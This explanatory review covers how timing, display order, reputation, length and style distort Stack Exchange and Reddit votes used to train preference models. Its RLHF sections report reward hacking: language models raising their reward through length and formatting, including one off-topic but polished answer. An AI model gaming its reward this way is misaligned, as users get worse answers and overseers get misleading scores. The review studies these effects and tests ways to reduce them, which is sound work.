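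Spangher and colleagues also used their text model to rank machine-written answers to mathematics questions, which they generated with Llama, Qwen and Phi models. The text model scored Llama's answers too high because it was itself a version of Llama, so the researchers removed those answers from the results. Rosset and colleagues' vote-trained model, by contrast, had scored unfamiliar machine writing too low. Both models were trained on data from people, and that data did not train them to ignore which machine had written an answer.

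## How timing, display order and earlier votes affect the count

Stack Exchange users vote on answers over a period of years. Each voter sees only the answers that exist at the time, ordered by earlier votes and shown with their current totals, whereas a poll gives everyone the same choices and hides the running result. An answer's net votes therefore depend partly on when its author posted it and how its first few readers reacted. A developer who turns votes into preference pairs treats these effects as judgments of the text.

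### The head start

An early answer has longer to collect votes. Suppose 200 people read a page before the second answer arrives, another 100 read it afterwards, and each answer gets an upvote from one in twenty of the readers who see it. The first answer ends up with 15 votes and the second with 5, although readers liked them equally. This pair would pass Stanford's suggested filter, and VPO with c = 1 would give the first answer a target of 73%.

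On Stack Exchange, the head start is often only a few hours. *The Myopia of Crowds*, which used data up to September 2014, reports a median wait of 2.8 hours for the first answer and 4.5 hours for the accepted one. It also found that an answer's age and order of arrival had little effect on voters' choices after controlling for other attributes, such as its position on the page. The head start seems to help mostly by moving an answer up the page before most readers arrive.

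Some early answers also lead in votes because they are better. The same study cites earlier research on Stack Overflow that found the first people to answer tended to have higher reputation than those who answered later. A correction that treated every early lead as luck would be too large.

### What voters rely on as answers multiply

*The Myopia of Crowds* analysed 23 million votes from 250 communities. For each vote, it reconstructed the state of the available answers just beforehand, including each answer's score, age, position on the page, readability, number of links and author's reputation. It then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each attribute was associated with getting the vote, running separate analyses for questions with two answers, three answers, and so on up to twenty.

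An answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the answers mattered most. As the number of answers grew, both became more important and voters' choices became easier to predict, even though a choice among twenty should be harder to predict than a choice between two.

Order of arrival mattered less on crowded pages, whereas it should have mattered more if later answers improved on earlier ones and voters favored the newest. That left the researchers with two other possible explanations. Readers who face many answers may fall back on shortcuts, or people who vote late may be less careful to begin with. Either would make vote totals less reliable on the busiest pages, which supply the most preference pairs unless the developer limits how many come from each page.

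However, the regression can't separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its quality. Earlier votes determine the order, so the top answers are probably better on average, and even voters who read every answer carefully would choose them more often.

### A change in how ties appeared

Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and then it began ordering them randomly. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used this change to measure how much a higher position on the page affects votes. They looked at Stack Overflow votes for one of two tied answers, on pages where the asker had not yet accepted an answer. Both answers showed the same score, so the score couldn't explain a preference between them.

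The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, it got about 45% of the votes when always listed first and 35% under random ordering. Random ordering lists it first half the time, so it must have got about 25% of the votes when listed lower.

If the higher place multiplies an answer's votes by a fixed factor, that factor must be about 1.6 to produce these shares of 45% in one order and 25% in the other. On the example page from earlier sections, the answer with 14 votes leads the one with 12 by a factor of only 1.17. Few pages have 15 answers, and the effect was smaller on pages with fewer, but even a much smaller effect could determine which of two close answers gets more votes.

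On long pages with random ordering, voters chose the newer of the two tied answers more often, so position was not the only influence on their votes. A newer answer has earned the same score in less time, so it is probably better, and voters may have recognised this from the text.

### Invented scores

Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They asked workers to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English. Workers saw either two or eight answers in random order. One group of 270 saw no scores. Another group of 228 saw invented scores, with the highest at the top, and was told that these showed how many people had chosen each answer before.

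With eight answers, both groups favoured those near the top. With two answers and no scores, workers chose the lower one more often, which the researchers couldn't fully explain. Adding invented scores reversed this preference, and 58% of choices went to the upper answer. With eight answers and invented scores, 68% of choices went to the top four.

The scores must have caused the reversal, because the order was random for both groups. But the size of a score made no detectable difference. Workers seem to have treated the top answer as the one others preferred, whether it led by two votes or fifty. The researchers' conclusion that scores have a negligible effect once place is taken into account should therefore be read as a claim about the size of the scores.

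When Burghardt and colleagues compared these results with real votes on non-technical sites, the upper of two answers got almost the same share in both. They infer that position usually matters more than quality. The match doesn't prove this, because different combinations of position and quality effects can produce the same share. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, as we would expect if the top answer was often better.

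The workers' votes also depended on the answers' text. The researchers averaged each answer's popularity over every position it appeared in, then compared pages that showed only the two oldest answers with pages that also showed six others. The same answers tended to be popular on both, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. Votes from randomly ordered pages can therefore indicate which answers people prefer.

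### Separating early votes from quality

A good answer gets votes early and late, so a correlation between early and late votes doesn't show that one causes the other. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to isolate the effect of early votes with instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't run an experiment.

The method needs something that changes an answer's early votes but has no other connection with its later ones. Dev and colleagues used the time and order in which answers arrived. An answer that comes second has less time to gather early votes than one that comes first, whatever its quality. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its arrival time and order, then measured how later votes varied with those predictions. If arrival time and order are otherwise unrelated to later votes,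 differences in quality do not bias the result, because the predictions contain no information about them.

They applied this to the English, Mathematics and Super User sites. For each question, they set a cutoff at the point when 5% of all votes on its answers had come in, and estimated how an answer's votes and position then affected the votes it got afterwards. The table compares their estimates with those from an ordinary regression, which doesn't remove the effect of quality.

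| Site | Early votes, ordinary | Early votes, instrumental | Place, ordinary | Place, instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression made early votes look about twice as influential as they were, because it also credited them with the effect of quality. It understated the effect of place on two of the three sites. (The study numbers places from 1 at the top, so an advantage for high places should give negative figures. The researchers presumably reversed the scale.)

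The effect of early votes shrank as the cutoff moved later. On English, it fell from 0.44 at 5% of the votes to 0.29 at 30%, and Dev and colleagues conclude that the first few votes matter most. Part of this fall is expected because a later cutoff leaves fewer votes to influence.

The method assumes that an answer's arrival time is unrelated to its quality, which is doubtful here. Experts may answer sooner, and people who answer late can read the earlier answers and improve on them, so arrival time is probably related to quality. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the votes each author had received on earlier answers, but acknowledge that this is a poor measure of expertise. They also assumed that votes alone set the display order, although at the time accepted answers went to the top. The table is good evidence that early votes and position both affect vote counts on Stack Exchange, but the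 effect sizes are rough.

### One fake vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on an unnamed news site where users rate one another's comments. MIT News describes the site as similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote, so differences in quality can't explain the results.

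In a study of social influence bias, a fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because users corrected them. According to the study's abstract, some users changed their opinions, and some who wouldn't otherwise have voted did so. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a short summary of the study, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on its early ratings.

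An increase of 25% would take the accepted answer on our example page from 12 votes to 15, past the one with 14. The figure may not apply to Stack Exchange, since the effect varied by topic even on the news site, and programmers can test an answer, unlike a comment on the news. If the asymmetry also holds there, readers will correct an unfair first downvote on a good answer but not an undeserved first upvote on a weak one, which is a concern for training data.

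Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar test by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame. Their program randomly upvoted, downvoted or ignored 93,019 new Reddit posts, and this single vote had a large effect on scores four days later. An extra vote can sway later voters, and it also makes a post easier to find because Reddit ranks posts partly by votes. Stack Exchange scores also combine these effects, and a developer who only wants fair labels doesn't need to know how much each contributes.

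### Who wrote the answer and who voted

Stack Exchange shows the author's reputation and badges beside each answer. To find out whether these attract votes, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions the author had previously answered. Answering popular questions raises an author's standing without making the author more skilled, since an answer on a busy page earns more votes than an equally good one on a quiet page.

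They found a large effect for gold badges, 1.6 to 2.2 times what ordinary regression suggested, and a small one for reputation. But the comparison between the two is misleading, because both are on a logarithmic scale and authors differ far more in reputation than in gold badges. With all their adjustments, the estimates for the Mathematics site are 0.179 for gold badges and 0.055 for reputation, which they measured by the votes on an author's earlier posts. On these figures, a first gold badge raises an answer's votes by about 13%, while a hundredfold increase in reputation raises them by about 29%. (Both percentages apply to the vote total plus one.)

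Answering popular questions earns an author both reputation and badges, but the researchers estimated the effect of each one separately, so each estimate may include the effects of the others. The results suggest that an author's standing attracts votes, but they can't show which sign of standing readers notice. *The Myopia of Crowds* found that reputation had little to do with which answer on a page got the vote, so the effect may be modest.

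Voters differ from other readers too. They seem to rely less than askers on an answer's position. *The Myopia of Crowds* suggests this is because they needed 15 reputation points to vote, which usually means others had already upvoted something they wrote. If so, the free votes that Stack Overflow introduced in October 2025 may bring in voters who rely more on position. The group with voting rights is also narrow. Dev and colleagues cite a study in which women made up only 7% to 10% of participants on Stack Overflow and in two other software communities.

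Research reviewed by Dev and colleagues found that most Reddit users hadn't read the articles they voted on, and that Reddit scores poorly predicted which of two images people preferred when the scores were hidden. Voters on Q&A sites probably read answers more often, because someone with a problem has a reason to read them.

### The accepted answer's place

An answer gains votes more readily after the asker accepts it, but some of the extra votes could come from a better position on the page. *The Myopia of Crowds* interprets them as a sign that voters trust the asker's choice. Its data come from years when acceptance also moved an answer to the top of the page. The paper describes answers as ordered by score alone, so its adjustment for position may have missed this move.

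In September 2021, Stack Overflow began ranking accepted answers by votes, like any others, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the top place from that of the accepted mark. Accepted answers with fewer votes than a rival immediately lost the top place but kept the mark. The public data dump gives the day of every vote, so researchers could compare these answers' share of new votes before and after the change. They could use Super User, which kept the old order, to check whether voting habits were changing anyway. If the share fell on Stack Overflow but not on Super User, the difference would measure the effect of the top place on votes. Any remaining preference for accepted answers could reflect either the mark or their quality.

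### Which distortions reach the model

Some of these distortions matter less for training than for the site's readers. A lucky first vote is unrelated to the answer's text, so over millions of pairs it acts like a random labelling error and should leave a preference model's rankings mostly intact.

Answers written in five minutes probably don't read like answers written in a day, so if faster answers get more votes, a model can learn to favour whatever quick answers have in common. Reputation could have a similar effect if experienced users write in a similar style. Ranking answers by votes can then turn a small advantage from speed or reputation into a large vote gap, which rules based on the size of the gap would treat as strong evidence that one answer is better.

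### Keeping only the later winner

Stanford's Reddit data includes a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so extra time can't explain its lead.

Suppose someone posts the question on our example page at 9:00, and the answers arrive as follows.

| Posted | Net votes |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | 47 |
| 9:25 | 3 |
| 9:40 | 14 |
| 11:00 | 12 (accepted) |
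| Next day | −2 |

Only two of the ten pairs remain, 14 votes over 3 and 12 over 3. The answer with 47 votes is dropped because it came first and no later answer scored higher. The answer with −2 is dropped because it came last and scored lower than all the others. The preference model learns from this page only that two answers are better than the one with 3 votes.

The rule would discard about half of all pairs even if timing had no effect on votes. Where early answers tend to win, it discards more than half, including many pairs in which the early answer didn't win because of its timing. Reddit has enough comments to leave plenty of pairs. On Stack Exchange, most questions with several answers have fewer than six, so many pages would supply no pairs.

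The rule does not remove other distortions. The answer from 9:40 may have received a lucky upvote in its first minute, moved above the one from 9:25 and stayed there. Its author may have had gold badges that attracted votes. The author may also have borrowed the earlier answer's solution and added an example, which would make the later answer more useful, but partly because of someone else's work.

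The rule also creates a bias, because the chosen answer is the later one in every pair it keeps. Experts who answer quickly therefore appear in the data only when a later answer gets a higher score than theirs. A model that could tell from the text which answer came later would predict every label correctly, and later answers sometimes contain phrases like "as others have said" or "to add to the answer above". A preference model trained on such pairs may learn to reward these phrases, along with anything else that is more common in late answers.

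A developer can check for this by training a small model to guess from the text alone which of two answers came later. If the model is right much more than half the time, a model trained on the data the rule keeps will learn something about timing. A less strict version of the rule would also keep early winners whose lead was too large for the head start to explain.

### Allowing for exposure

Another approach is to count only the votes cast while both answers were on the page. Dev and colleagues mention a similar earlier proposal, which looks for the answer that got the most votes after most of the answers had arrived. Suppose the answer with 12 votes was posted two days after the one with 14, which already had 6. The older answer has since gained 8 votes and the newer one 12, so the label changes to favor the newer one. This method keeps pairs in which the earlier answer wins, as long as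 it also gets more votes after the later one arrives. However, the older answer was still displayed higher when the newer one arrived, and the data dump gives only the day of each vote, which is too coarse when two answers arrive within hours of each other.

Display order needs a separate correction. Search engines have the same problem with clicks, because people click more on the first result, and a common remedy is to give more weight to clicks on results that fewer people see. A developer could weight votes the same way. If readers reach the lower of two answers only two thirds as often, each of its votes would count as 1.5, so its 12 votes would count as 18 and outweigh 14 votes for the upper answer.

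The data needed to estimate such weights exist, at least roughly. Burghardt and colleagues added up votes in sequence to reconstruct each answer's score, and so its likely position on the page, just before every vote. Answers with tied scores have also appeared in random order since 2009, a continuing experiment that a developer could use to estimate the weights. The weights would have to differ between sites, since Dev and colleagues found that position mattered more than twice as much on Super User as on Mathematics.

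Developers who train on votes know about these problems but don't always correct for them. Rosset and colleagues note that an answer's position can influence votes and that popular answers tend to become more popular for reasons unrelated to their content. They used the votes anyway because they reasoned that votes generally agree with usefulness. Spangher and colleagues test whether any of their criteria for good answers are proxies for something outside the text, such as the time of day when the author posted. This test can expose a misleading criterion, but it doesn't estimate how many people saw each answer, and correcting the votes themselves would require that estimate.

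The site could also collect better votes. Burghardt and colleagues suggest first showing new answers in random order without scores, then ranking them by the votes they get in that period. Dev and colleagues propose hiding scores and badges until a reader has voted, or delaying all voting for a fixed period based on how long answers usually take to arrive. Random order would make readers look through more weak answers to find a good one, so a short trial period is more practical than a permanent change. A trial period would also do little for existing training data. Stack Overflow gets fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, so nearly all the votes that developers can use come from pages that showed the best-scoring answers first.

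## Length and style in voted answers

A preference model can detect an answer's length from the text, unlike a lucky first vote. If longer answers win slightly more often, the model can learn to favour length, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to write longer answers.

### Are longer answers better?

Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and votes across all their Stack Exchange answers. They consider this natural, since longer answers usually take more effort and may therefore be better. But pooling answers from busy and quiet pages can hide much of the relationship between length and votes, as it can with the relationship between votes and acceptance.

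*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer wins in 59.6% of the preference pairs it uses from Hugging Face's Stack Exchange collection.

*The Myopia of Crowds* cites a study of Yahoo! Answers in which length was one of the two best predictors of which answer the asker would choose, although it mattered less when there were many answers. On Stack Exchange, by contrast, voters rely more on an answer's share of the total words as the number of answers grows. This is hard to explain by quality alone, since a reader facing fifteen answers has good reason to want a short one. A long answer also takes up more of the screen, which the researchers suspect helps it win votes.

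*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) found that longer code on Stack Overflow tended to contain more violations of good practice, such as throwing overly general errors. This makes length a poor guarantee of quality, but it doesn't show that long code is worse per line, since more lines give an author more chances to make mistakes.

Longer answers probably win partly because they explain more and partly because readers notice them. Researchers can't separate these effects using votes alone, but they could by showing some readers a full answer and others a condensed version with the same content.

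### From a slight preference to a strong one

Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter preference model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs. They then had a language model write eight answers to each question in a set, and measured the correlation between an answer's length and the preference model's score for it. They repeated this with the human-labelled WebGPT comparisons and with RLCD, a dataset whose creators prompted a language model for better and worse replies and labelled them accordingly.

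| Training data | Longer answer wins | Preference model's accuracy | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT labels favoured length the least, but the model trained on them relied on it the most. That model was also the least accurate, which suggests that a preference model relies on length when it can learn little else.

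A preference model trained on votes can exaggerate the voters' preference for length. Suppose a model could see only the lengths of two Stack Exchange answers. Voters prefer the longer answer in 59.6% of pairs, so the model would be right most often by choosing it every time. The pairwise loss would keep the gap between the two scores small, at ln(0.596 / 0.404), or about 0.39, but a language model trained to raise its score would still be rewarded for writing more. Real preference models can see the text, but they can still rely on length when the rest of the text doesn't clearly favor one answer.

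Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked individual pairs through training. The models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When they strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, including when they were wrong. These results fit Askell and colleagues' suspicion that a model trained on the pairwise loss alone relies on trivial features.

### How much of the RLHF gain was length

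Singhal and colleagues then used each preference model for RLHF. On Stack Exchange questions, the average answer grew from 203 tokens to 257, which was about the maximum they allowed. They sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens each and compared scores before and after training within each group, so that any gain within a group had to come from something other than length.

After the adjustment for length, 53.4% of the increase in reward remained on Stack Exchange, compared with 27.2% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. Longer answers accounted for the rest. The Stack Exchange figure is higher partly because the language model's answers there were already close to the maximum length before RLHF, so it had little room to raise its reward by writing more.

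The researchers also replaced the preference model with a formula that ignored everything but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

One experiment on Stack Exchange data used a reward formula based only on length, with a target of 250 tokens. A 200-token answer would earn 0.8 regardless of its content. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the language model before RLHF. Answers from the model trained on votes won 58% of the comparisons, and answers from the model trained on the length formula won 59%. Generating eight answers and keeping the longest won 57%.

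The judges may have favoured length, so these figures don't prove that longer answers were more helpful. But they make the 53.4% less encouraging. The language model learned to raise its preference-model score in ways unrelated to length, yet the judges didn't prefer its answers to those from a model rewarded only for length.

Some of the answers are poor. One question is about how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. Before RLHF, the model's answer was little more than a list of links. After RLHF, it was long and formatted but about Android instead, with code and a chatty "Edit" at the end, like one a forum user might add later.

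### Which remedies worked

Singhal and colleagues tried changing the reinforcement learning and the preference data. The table shows the results for Stack Exchange. The last column is the share of comparisons each version won against standard RLHF.

| Version | Average length in tokens | Wins against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 203 | 42% |
| Standard RLHF | 257 | 50% |
| Stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model | 250 | 45% |
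| Rescaled rewards | 249 | 46% |
| Preference pairs balanced by length | 148 | 57% |
| Extra pairs with answers to other questions | 256 | 58% |
| Only pairs on which an earlier preference model had low confidence | 244 | 44% |

On Stack Exchange, subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail, as did leaving long answers out of training. In both cases, the reward no longer rose.

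Balancing worked best against length. For each difference in length, such as 20 tokens, the researchers dropped pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. After RLHF, the language model wrote shorter answers than it had before, and the judges preferred them to the much longer standard ones. Any bias among the judges towards longer answers would have favoured the standard ones, so this result is good evidence that the answers improved.

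The balanced preference model was less accurate on test pairs, at 61.9% instead of 70%. Some of that drop is expected if the test pairs still favoured longer answers, because the model could no longer gain from guessing by length. Balancing also reduces the amount of data. If longer answers win 59.6% of pairs whatever the difference in length, a developer must discard about a fifth of the pairs, which is acceptable when there are millions of vote-based pairs.

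In each extra pair, the losing answer to one question counted as better than a winning answer to another. Adding these pairs made the preference model slightly more accurate and less reliant on length, but the language model's answers stayed as long as before. They still won 58% of comparisons, so a developer can improve answers without shortening them.

Neither remedy worked as well elsewhere. On WebGPT, the preference model was barely better than guessing after balancing, and on RLCD the correlation between length and score stayed at 0.62. Votes on technical answers seem to contain enough information about qualities other than length for a model to learn from once length no longer helps.

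### What more votes changed

Wang and colleagues trained on up to 150 times as many pairs, so their WorldPM models show whether more data reduces the reliance on length. They measured it with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each pair. One is whether the first answer is longer, and the other is whether it wins:

φ = (n11 × n00 − n10 × n01) / √(n1· × n0· × n·1 × n·0)

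Here n11 counts the pairs in which the first answer is longer and wins, n10 those in which it is longer and loses, n01 those in which it is shorter and wins, and n00 those in which it is shorter and loses. A dot marks a total, so n1· counts all pairs in which the first answer is longer. If the order of the two answers is random, φ is twice the share of pairs won by the longer answer, minus 1. Singhal and colleagues' 59.6% corresponds to a φ of about 0.19.

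Wang and colleagues used φ to measure how strongly the voters' and the model's choices correlated with length and Markdown formatting. At every size, the model's choices correlated more strongly with both features than the voters' did. For both voters and model, the correlation with formatting was weaker than the correlation with length. The model's correlations generally fell towards the voters' with more training pairs and with larger models.

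Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer won, which was the more common case, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter answer won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed fairly steady, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

We can estimate the early exaggeration by assuming that longer answers won 59.6% of these pairs too. The model would then have chosen the longer answer 66% of the time, giving a φ of about 0.32, compared with 0.19 for the voters. Its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer won would have to rise from 57% to about 73% for it to choose longer answers only as often as the voters did.

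Too little training therefore explains part of the length bias, but training on more votes can remove only the part that the model added to the voters' own bias. A model that predicted every vote correctly would still choose the longer answer as often as voters do. Developers who want a model to choose it less often need to change the data, as Singhal and colleagues did by balancing it.

WorldPM's preference for long answers weakened in practice. In the best-of-256 experiment, later versions picked shorter answers than earlier ones, and the largest model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

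### Correcting test scores for style

A preference model that relies less on length can look worse on a test whose judges like long answers. Style control is meant to correct for this. Wang and colleagues measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its Markdown lists, headings and bold passages. For each of these four features, they divided the difference between the two answers by the sum, then rescaled the result. Before rescaling, a 200-token gap gives a value of 0.5 for answers of 300 and 100 tokens, but 0.1 for answers of 1,100 and 900.

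They then combined these differences with the gap between the preference model's scores:

R = α × (score gap) + β × (style differences)

Each feature has its own β. A regression fits the weights so that R predicts the test's own labels as well as possible. Suppose α is 1 and the β for length is 0.6, and ignore the rescaling. If the preference model scores the 100-token answer 0.2 higher than the 300-token one, the correction adds 0.3 in favour of the longer answer, and R favours it by 0.1. The formula now accounts for the judges' preference for longer answers, so the preference model is no longer penalised for lacking it.

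The correction for style hardly changed results on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines, but it made a large difference on labels from Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4. That difference grew as WorldPM trained on more votes, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that style partly explains WorldPM's poor progress on subjective tests.

Style can distort objective tests too. In one set of programming answers from Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation (φ) between length and correctness was −0.62, so the shorter answer was correct about 81% of the time. A preference model could have scored well on that set just by choosing short answers, so Wang and colleagues removed it.

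During RLHF, however, the language model receives the uncorrected score, so raw accuracy is the better guide, and it shows a larger benefit from votes. The table gives accuracy on the three adversarial tests for 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on HelpSteer2.

| Test | Raw, no votes | Raw, votes first | Corrected, no votes | Corrected, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat hard | 62.5 | 74.9 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
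| RM-Bench, planted errors | 51.9 | 65.1 | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| OffsetBias | 63.8 | 82.4 | 78.9 | 86.6 |

Without training on votes first, the model was barely better than chance at finding planted errors until the correction removed the influence of style. Training on votes first raised raw accuracy by 12 to 19 points and corrected accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Although votes favour longer answers, training on them here made the model less easily misled by style, presumably because it had learned to use other features from millions of pairs. The benefit was less consistent at 72 billion parameters, where raw accuracy on planted errors fell slightly.

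### Tone and community norms on Reddit

Style control covers only length and formatting. The best evidence on tone comes from Reddit, where votes reward some qualities that raters dislike.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such qualities without specifying them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network to describe each difference with a few of 32 features. They used a language model to put the features into words. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

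On Reddit, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were 10 percentage points more likely to win. The increase was 8 points for definitive, unqualified answers, 7 for informal language or slang, and 3 for jokes in place of advice. These correlations don't show that adding slang to a comment would win it votes, but a preference model can learn them whether or not they are causal.

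Movva and colleagues also used a language model to look for the same features in several datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Informality made a response less likely to be preferred in PRISM, whose conversations often concern contested subjects such as religion and abortion. A developer who trains a preference model on Reddit votes and then on Anthropic's comparisons therefore trains it to score jokes higher and then lower.

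Reddit's voters and Anthropic's raters differed less on confidence. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. So the raters' choices, not just forum votes, may have encouraged the mistake that Bai and colleagues' preference models made about American elections.

Reddit's forums also differ from one another. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) studied votes in 45 of them. They used a large language model to rewrite comments, changing one quality at a time, such as formality or humour, and trained small models on the results to recognise 19 qualities. A preference model then learned how much weight to give each quality in each forum.

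Verbosity mattered most in AskHistorians, which expects thorough, well-researched answers. Sarcasm mattered most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad orders to the letter, and supportiveness mattered most in a forum for people raised by narcissists. The weights measure how much a quality matters but not whether voters like it, so Li and colleagues also checked some of the correlations. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.12 with preference in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs, a forum for animated images. Both correlations are weak, but a model trained on the two forums together would learn a compromise that suits neither.

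The 19 qualities improved accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues' model averaged 84.9%, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without them. Accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from the month after the training data ended, so a lot of what the model had learned about these forums no longer applied.

Neither study covers Stack Exchange, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as programming and mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues got similar benchmark results from different parts of Stack Exchange. Its sites may therefore share more norms than Reddit's forums do, though the benchmarks weren't designed to detect a taste for jokes or slang. Movva and colleagues' method needs only pairs and labels, so a developer could apply it to Stack Exchange's less technical sites before training on their votes.

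## Correctness, security and age of highly voted answers

Voters can reasonably disagree about an answer's length or jokes, but researchers can check some answers for objective faults, such as code that leaks a password. The most detailed checks concern security, where readers are especially likely to miss a mistake because insecure code usually runs.

### Secure and insecure answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied Stack Overflow answers with Java code for tasks such as encrypting text or connecting to a protected website. They kept the 8,690 snippets that appeared in similar form at least twice and labelled them by hand using fixed criteria. Code counted as insecure if, for example, it used a broken hash function or trusted any certificate a server presented.

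Of the 1,429 answers that dealt with security, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. The worst area was SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. Of the answers on public-key encryption, 94% were secure.

The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. But a few very popular answers can dominate an average, and a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Pages with insecure answers also had about twice as many views. Voters probably didn't prefer insecure code, but their votes carried almost no information about security.

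Askers had accepted 536 of the answers, and 45% of those were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Among answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure.

With SSL/TLS, for example, a program fails to connect because it can't verify the server's certificate, and an answer provides code that switches the check off. The asker tries it and the error disappears, but the connection is now open to attack, which the asker can't tell from running the program. The largest group of similar insecure snippets contained 32 copies of this kind of code, and askers had accepted 13 of the answers. One answer included a warning against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment about the danger. The other 25 had no warning.

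Other studies measure how often posts misuse application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands a program uses to call a library. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work in which 31% of the Stack Overflow posts examined misused Java's standard APIs. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, a 2023 review, reports misuse rates of 48% to 90% for security code in forum posts. It also cites studies that found misuse in nearly all the finished applications they examined, so forum code may be no worse than the code programmers write for their products.

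Preference training depends on which of two answers on the same page gets more votes. Fischer and colleagues compared secure and insecure answers across different pages, so voters might favor secure answers more often when they can see both kinds together. The overall rates matter more for instruction tuning, because a model that imitates top-voted answers will learn insecure code whenever no safer answer received more votes.

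### How answers go out of date

Some insecure answers were reasonable when posted. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used TLS 1.0, in which researchers later found serious weaknesses.

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched a data dump from August 2017 for answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated", and found 52,177. A quarter of the sample they checked by hand was not obsolete, so they kept sampling until they had 669 obsolete answers.

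Users had updated the obsolete answer in 20.5% of these cases and added a new answer in 6.3%. These responses took 118 days on average. Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker moved the acceptance mark, although the data may not show marks that askers withdrew.

These cases include only answers that a reader criticised. Another count in the same study avoids that problem by covering answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Of 21,591 such answers, 10,793 cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those (5.7%). Some of the others may still be right, since a new RFC can leave the relevant rule unchanged.

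Of the obsolete answers in the checked sample, 63.8% still worked for people with older software. Of the flagged answers, 58.4% drew the complaint within a day of posting, so they were probably out of date from the start.

Vote totals change slowly in response to these changes. A Stack Exchange vote locks after a few minutes, and the voter can change it only if someone later edits the answer. Few voters would come back years later to change a vote. A new reader can downvote the answer but loses reputation by doing so.

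Suppose a software update breaks the answer with 47 votes on our example page, and someone posts a working replacement. If the page then gets four upvotes a month, three for the replacement and one for the broken answer, the gap closes by two votes a month. The replacement takes about two years to catch up, and until then a developer who uses the totals will label the broken answer as better. If the page got only one upvote a month on average, split in the same proportion, catching up would take about eight years. The old answer's higher place on the page would slow the change.

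### Errors that readers do correct

Readers fix some mistakes quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a commenter pointed out an obsolete command within two minutes and the author corrected the answer. Almost 45% of the complaints they checked included an updated solution. Fischer and colleagues describe a page where the accepted answer, from 2011, recommended DES, an insecure encryption method. Several commenters objected, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013. Fischer and colleagues found few corrections like this, but each year from 2012, more secure answers were posted than insecure ones.

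Editing is also common outside Stack Overflow. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) examined 170 other sites in the network. On the median site, authors revised 27% of their answers within 30 days, and other users revised 6%. Many of these edits may only have fixed spelling or layout.

An edit improves an answer's text in the data dump, but the answer keeps the votes that readers gave the earlier version. Developers usually build preference pairs from questions and answers alone, so if a comment warns that a highly voted answer is obsolete, the model is trained on the answer and its score without the warning.

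Votes still contain some information about correctness, since training on more of them improved the largest WorldPM model's results on tests with an answer key. They may be useful on average even if they don't reflect hidden faults such as insecure code.

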